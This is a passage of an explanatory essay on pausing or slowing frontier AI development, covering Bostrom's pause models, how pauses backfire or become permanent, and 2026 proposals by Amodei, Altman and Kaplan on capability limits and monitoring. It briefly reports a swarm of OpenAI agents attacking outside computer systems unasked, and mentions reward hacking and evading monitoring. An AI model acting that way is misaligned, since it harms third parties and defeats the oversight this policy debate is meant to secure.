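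| One government stops its own companies | About a year in the United States, if China continues | The government lifts it, or companies meet a safety standard | Work moves abroad or into the military |
| Countries agree on a ban | Years, possibly decades | The countries end it, or the agreement collapses | Members cheat, or nobody can lift the ban |

Bostrom finds the leader's pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself. If the evidence of danger is very clear, the first rival to catch up might agree to stop too. But a few months may achieve little. At the steady rate in the worked example, 3.6 months of safety work removes about 3% of the launch risk. At the much faster rate Bostrom expects just after a system is ready, it removes about 30%. The value of the pause therefore depends almost entirely on whether safety work does speed up at that point.

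A national moratorium can last longer, but it involves politics. Bostrom thinks a government is more likely to end it at the right time if officials introduced it for practical reasons than if a popular movement against AI forced it through. Allowing a launch once developers meet a safety standard seems better in theory than a complete ban, though he doubts anyone could write the standard precisely enough.

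An international ban could stop development everywhere, which makes it both the strongest pause and the hardest to end. Bostrom also describes a more modest agreement for a time when the United States and China are level, so that neither could pause alone without falling behind. Both countries would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that their biggest AI centres were idle.

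### How a pause can backfire

The simplest danger of a delay is that developers will evade it. Development may continue in secret, or move to less careful companies and less cooperative countries. Countries that sign an agreement may run secret programmes, and domestic companies may fill in forms without reducing the danger. Suppose a careful developer can cut its launch risk from 20% to 12% by pausing for a year, but a careless rival with a 40% launch risk might launch first. The pause lowers the total risk only if the chance that the rival launches first is below about 29%.

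The AI Futures Project replies that an American pause would slow China too. Chinese companies train their models partly on the output of American ones and use algorithms discovered in America. The group puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. The United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. Racing might not protect the lead, because American companies cannot yet stop foreign governments from stealing their models. These are reasonable arguments for a short pause, but they give little support for a long pause that China doesn't join.

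A pause that exempts national security can also push AI development into military programmes with less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. Calls for a pause may even intensify competition by drawing attention to AI's strategic importance, and accusations of cheating could lead to conflict. Bostrom accepts that an international agreement with effective inspections that also covered military work would avoid some of these problems, but such an agreement would be much harder to reach.

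People who call for a pause can lose credibility. If they get one too early, the public may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would be useful. If they are ignored and no catastrophe follows, others may dismiss their later warnings, even if the danger was real and only luck prevented harm. Bostrom also worries that campaigns will radicalise some supporters and lead AI companies to unite against safety researchers.

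The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing development early would set a precedent and teach regulators how to do it competently. A government that plans to wait for the right moment may change its mind or recognise the moment too late. Even so, the group's members disagree about whether to start slowing development aggressively now, though all favour a moderate trial first. Bostrom grants that even a failed campaign for delay might bring more money for safety research.

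Enforcement also concentrates power. A body strong enough to stop AI development everywhere might use its powers for other purposes, and a government that controlled the only advanced AI programme might use it to seize power. Supporters of a ban reply that a race to superintelligence creates a greater danger of concentrated power. Some rules are also easier to abuse than others. The AI Futures Project notes that a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it dislikes, whereas a limit on computing power for research would apply equally to every leading company.

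Bostrom also worries about recession, longer exposure to existing dangers and the overhang discussed earlier. A badly run pause could therefore do more harm than good, but he gives no probabilities, so his list doesn't show that most pauses would.

### How a pause becomes permanent

A pause can also continue long after the reasons for it have gone. One cause is *hyperbolic discounting*, people's tendency to give far more weight to what happens now than to what happens slightly later. Bostrom illustrates this with a swimmer who keeps balking at the cold water.

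Suppose officials feel 10 units of dread about a launch, give double weight to anything that happens today, and lose benefits worth 6 for each year of delay. Planning ahead, they would rather launch in ten years than in eleven, because the extra year only loses benefits. But when the tenth year comes, launching today feels like a loss of 20, while launching next year feels like a loss of 10 + 6 = 16. So they postpone it, and the following year they face the same choice.

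A launch can keep being postponed even if nobody is inconsistent. Bostrom imagines that the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, so they have a personal interest in waiting. By the time their chosen date arrives, similar people have replaced them and have their own reasons to wait.

In the worked example, using the earlier death rates by age, the best wait for a 40-year-old is about 19 years. If 40-year-olds were always in charge, they would keep postponing until the launch risk fell to 0.8%, after about 39 years. Replacing decision-makers as they age roughly doubles the delay, but the delay still ends because further safety gains eventually become too small to justify waiting, even for a 40-year-old.

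Rivalry makes a pause hard to start, but it can also make the pause easier to end. A worldwide ban removes that pressure, so it might never be lifted. Its supporters can reduce this danger by agreeing from the start on the conditions for ending it, as the organisers of the 1974 moratorium did by tying it to a conference. But holding a conference is much easier than proving that superintelligence is safe, and if nobody can meet the condition, the ban will be permanent.

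### Proposals to slow AI in 2026

During 2026, people inside the AI industry began to propose delays themselves. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. In the passage quoted by the AI Futures Project, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. Their request left open who would use those tools and when a slowdown should end.

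The AI Futures Project's own plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is more ambitious. According to Semafor, it would have the United States and China pause the most advanced AI research for a couple of years while the industry works out how to develop AI safely. To make cheating difficult, it would convert chips so they could run existing AI but not train new models, and would make all AI research public. The group also proposes what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction" to guard against overhang if the agreement collapsed.

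Semafor's writer thinks the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale because it depends on world leaders putting aside politics and self-interest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the group, replied that the aim was careful analysis rather than persuasion. That is a fair defence of the plan as research, but it does not make it more feasible.

In August, the group suggested four measures that the US government could impose without China:

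- A temporary pause on improving the most advanced models, during which companies could use all their computing power to serve customers.
- A rule that companies use at least, say, 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research that they publish.
- A rule that companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- A limit on the danger each company may create, based on estimates by outside assessors.

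Independent auditors inside the companies would check compliance. The first measure would end once one of the others was ready. The others would have no fixed end date, though the government could loosen them if China sped up. The group prefers the last measure in principle because it would reward companies for reducing danger rather than merely for going slowly, but admits that companies would press the assessors to give low estimates.

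Its example limit is a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per company per month. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the combined risk would be about 42%. The group calls the limit enormously high by aviation standards, yet thinks even this might be extremely difficult to meet. If so, a limit strict enough to satisfy most people would probably amount to a ban.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed slowing AI development rather than halting it. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. Amodei thinks that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, but that an extra year or two of research on today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

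The essay sets out three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, those governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. The slowdown would have no fixed end date because the aim is to let safety work keep up.

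OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also backed it but expected companies to withhold new capabilities from the public rather than slow their research, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's version would delay public release but leave the most capable models running inside the companies.

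Governments were less welcoming. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, and that China's *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump and six AI companies did sign a voluntary safety accord on 29 September. The companies agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. These measures might make a later slowdown easier to verify, but they don't require one.

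### From promises to rules

OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that they can pause briefly on their own. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. In November, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, that dozens of engineers moved to safety and security work, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

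Six weeks is a short delay that would remove about 1% of the launch risk at the steady rate in the worked example, or 13% at the fastest rate in Bostrom's model. The company also decides for itself when it has done enough, as Waymo did in its first pause.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for legislation to go further by requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that public agencies or licensed testers could block training or release. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. If a new generation takes six months and the wait adds 75 days, development slows by about 30%. The slowdown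 would be smaller if companies could do useful work with older models during the wait.

Critics disagree about whether these rules would be too weak or too convenient for Anthropic. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that companies could easily game risk reports and that audits might have no real consequences. Outside evaluators have received less access than companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slowdown. A rule that slowed everyone equally could preserve Anthropic's lead.

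UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports the economist Alex Tabarrok's reply that companies usually capture regulation slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the debate about AI is public and most people are wary of the industry. UA.News also points out that competitors who agreed among themselves to slow down might be breaking the law against cartels. This is a strong practical reason to prefer legislation, whatever the companies' motives.

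Amodei still thinks a complete pause is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because AI's benefits are so large. thezvi replies that the concern about authoritarian states applies mainly if America pauses without China, and that America's lead gives it more room to do so than Amodei thinks. Amodei has not said whether a pause would be desirable if every country took part. His answer would show how much of his objection is about rivals rather than lost benefits.

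### Deciding when a limit has been reached

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards, starting with people's ability to monitor the AI, before passing each limit. Each limit would therefore hold until the safeguards were ready, with no fixed end date. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved.

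The proposal relies on shared standards and gives governments no specific role. Diario TI notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. These gaps are serious in the race models, because a company that keeps its promise may lose to one that doesn't. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow similar standards.

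They favour setting the limits by *perplexity*, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower score means better predictions. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called *loss*. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and models below 0.8 have shown transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* explains that, under Pachocki's plan, companies would promise not to cross a given level until they had reached a definite milestone in monitoring AI.

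Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss measures only the first stage of training. In the second, reinforcement learning, models practise tasks and are rewarded for doing them well, which can make them much more capable without changing the loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal version of a broad capability index.

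| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Kaplan also thinks companies could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to pursue rewards in unintended ways. Comparing companies is also difficult because, as thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the score depends on the training data and on how a model divides text into pieces. thezvi still finds it useful as one measure among several.

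Kaplan would combine tests of finished models with direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, records of how much AI speeds up research, and auditors inside companies. Companies would also wait before using a new model to build its successor. The wait is probably the easiest measure to enforce, since an auditor only needs to know when training finished and how the company has used the model since. But unless a regulator can extend it, the wait ends on schedule even if no one has made the model safer.
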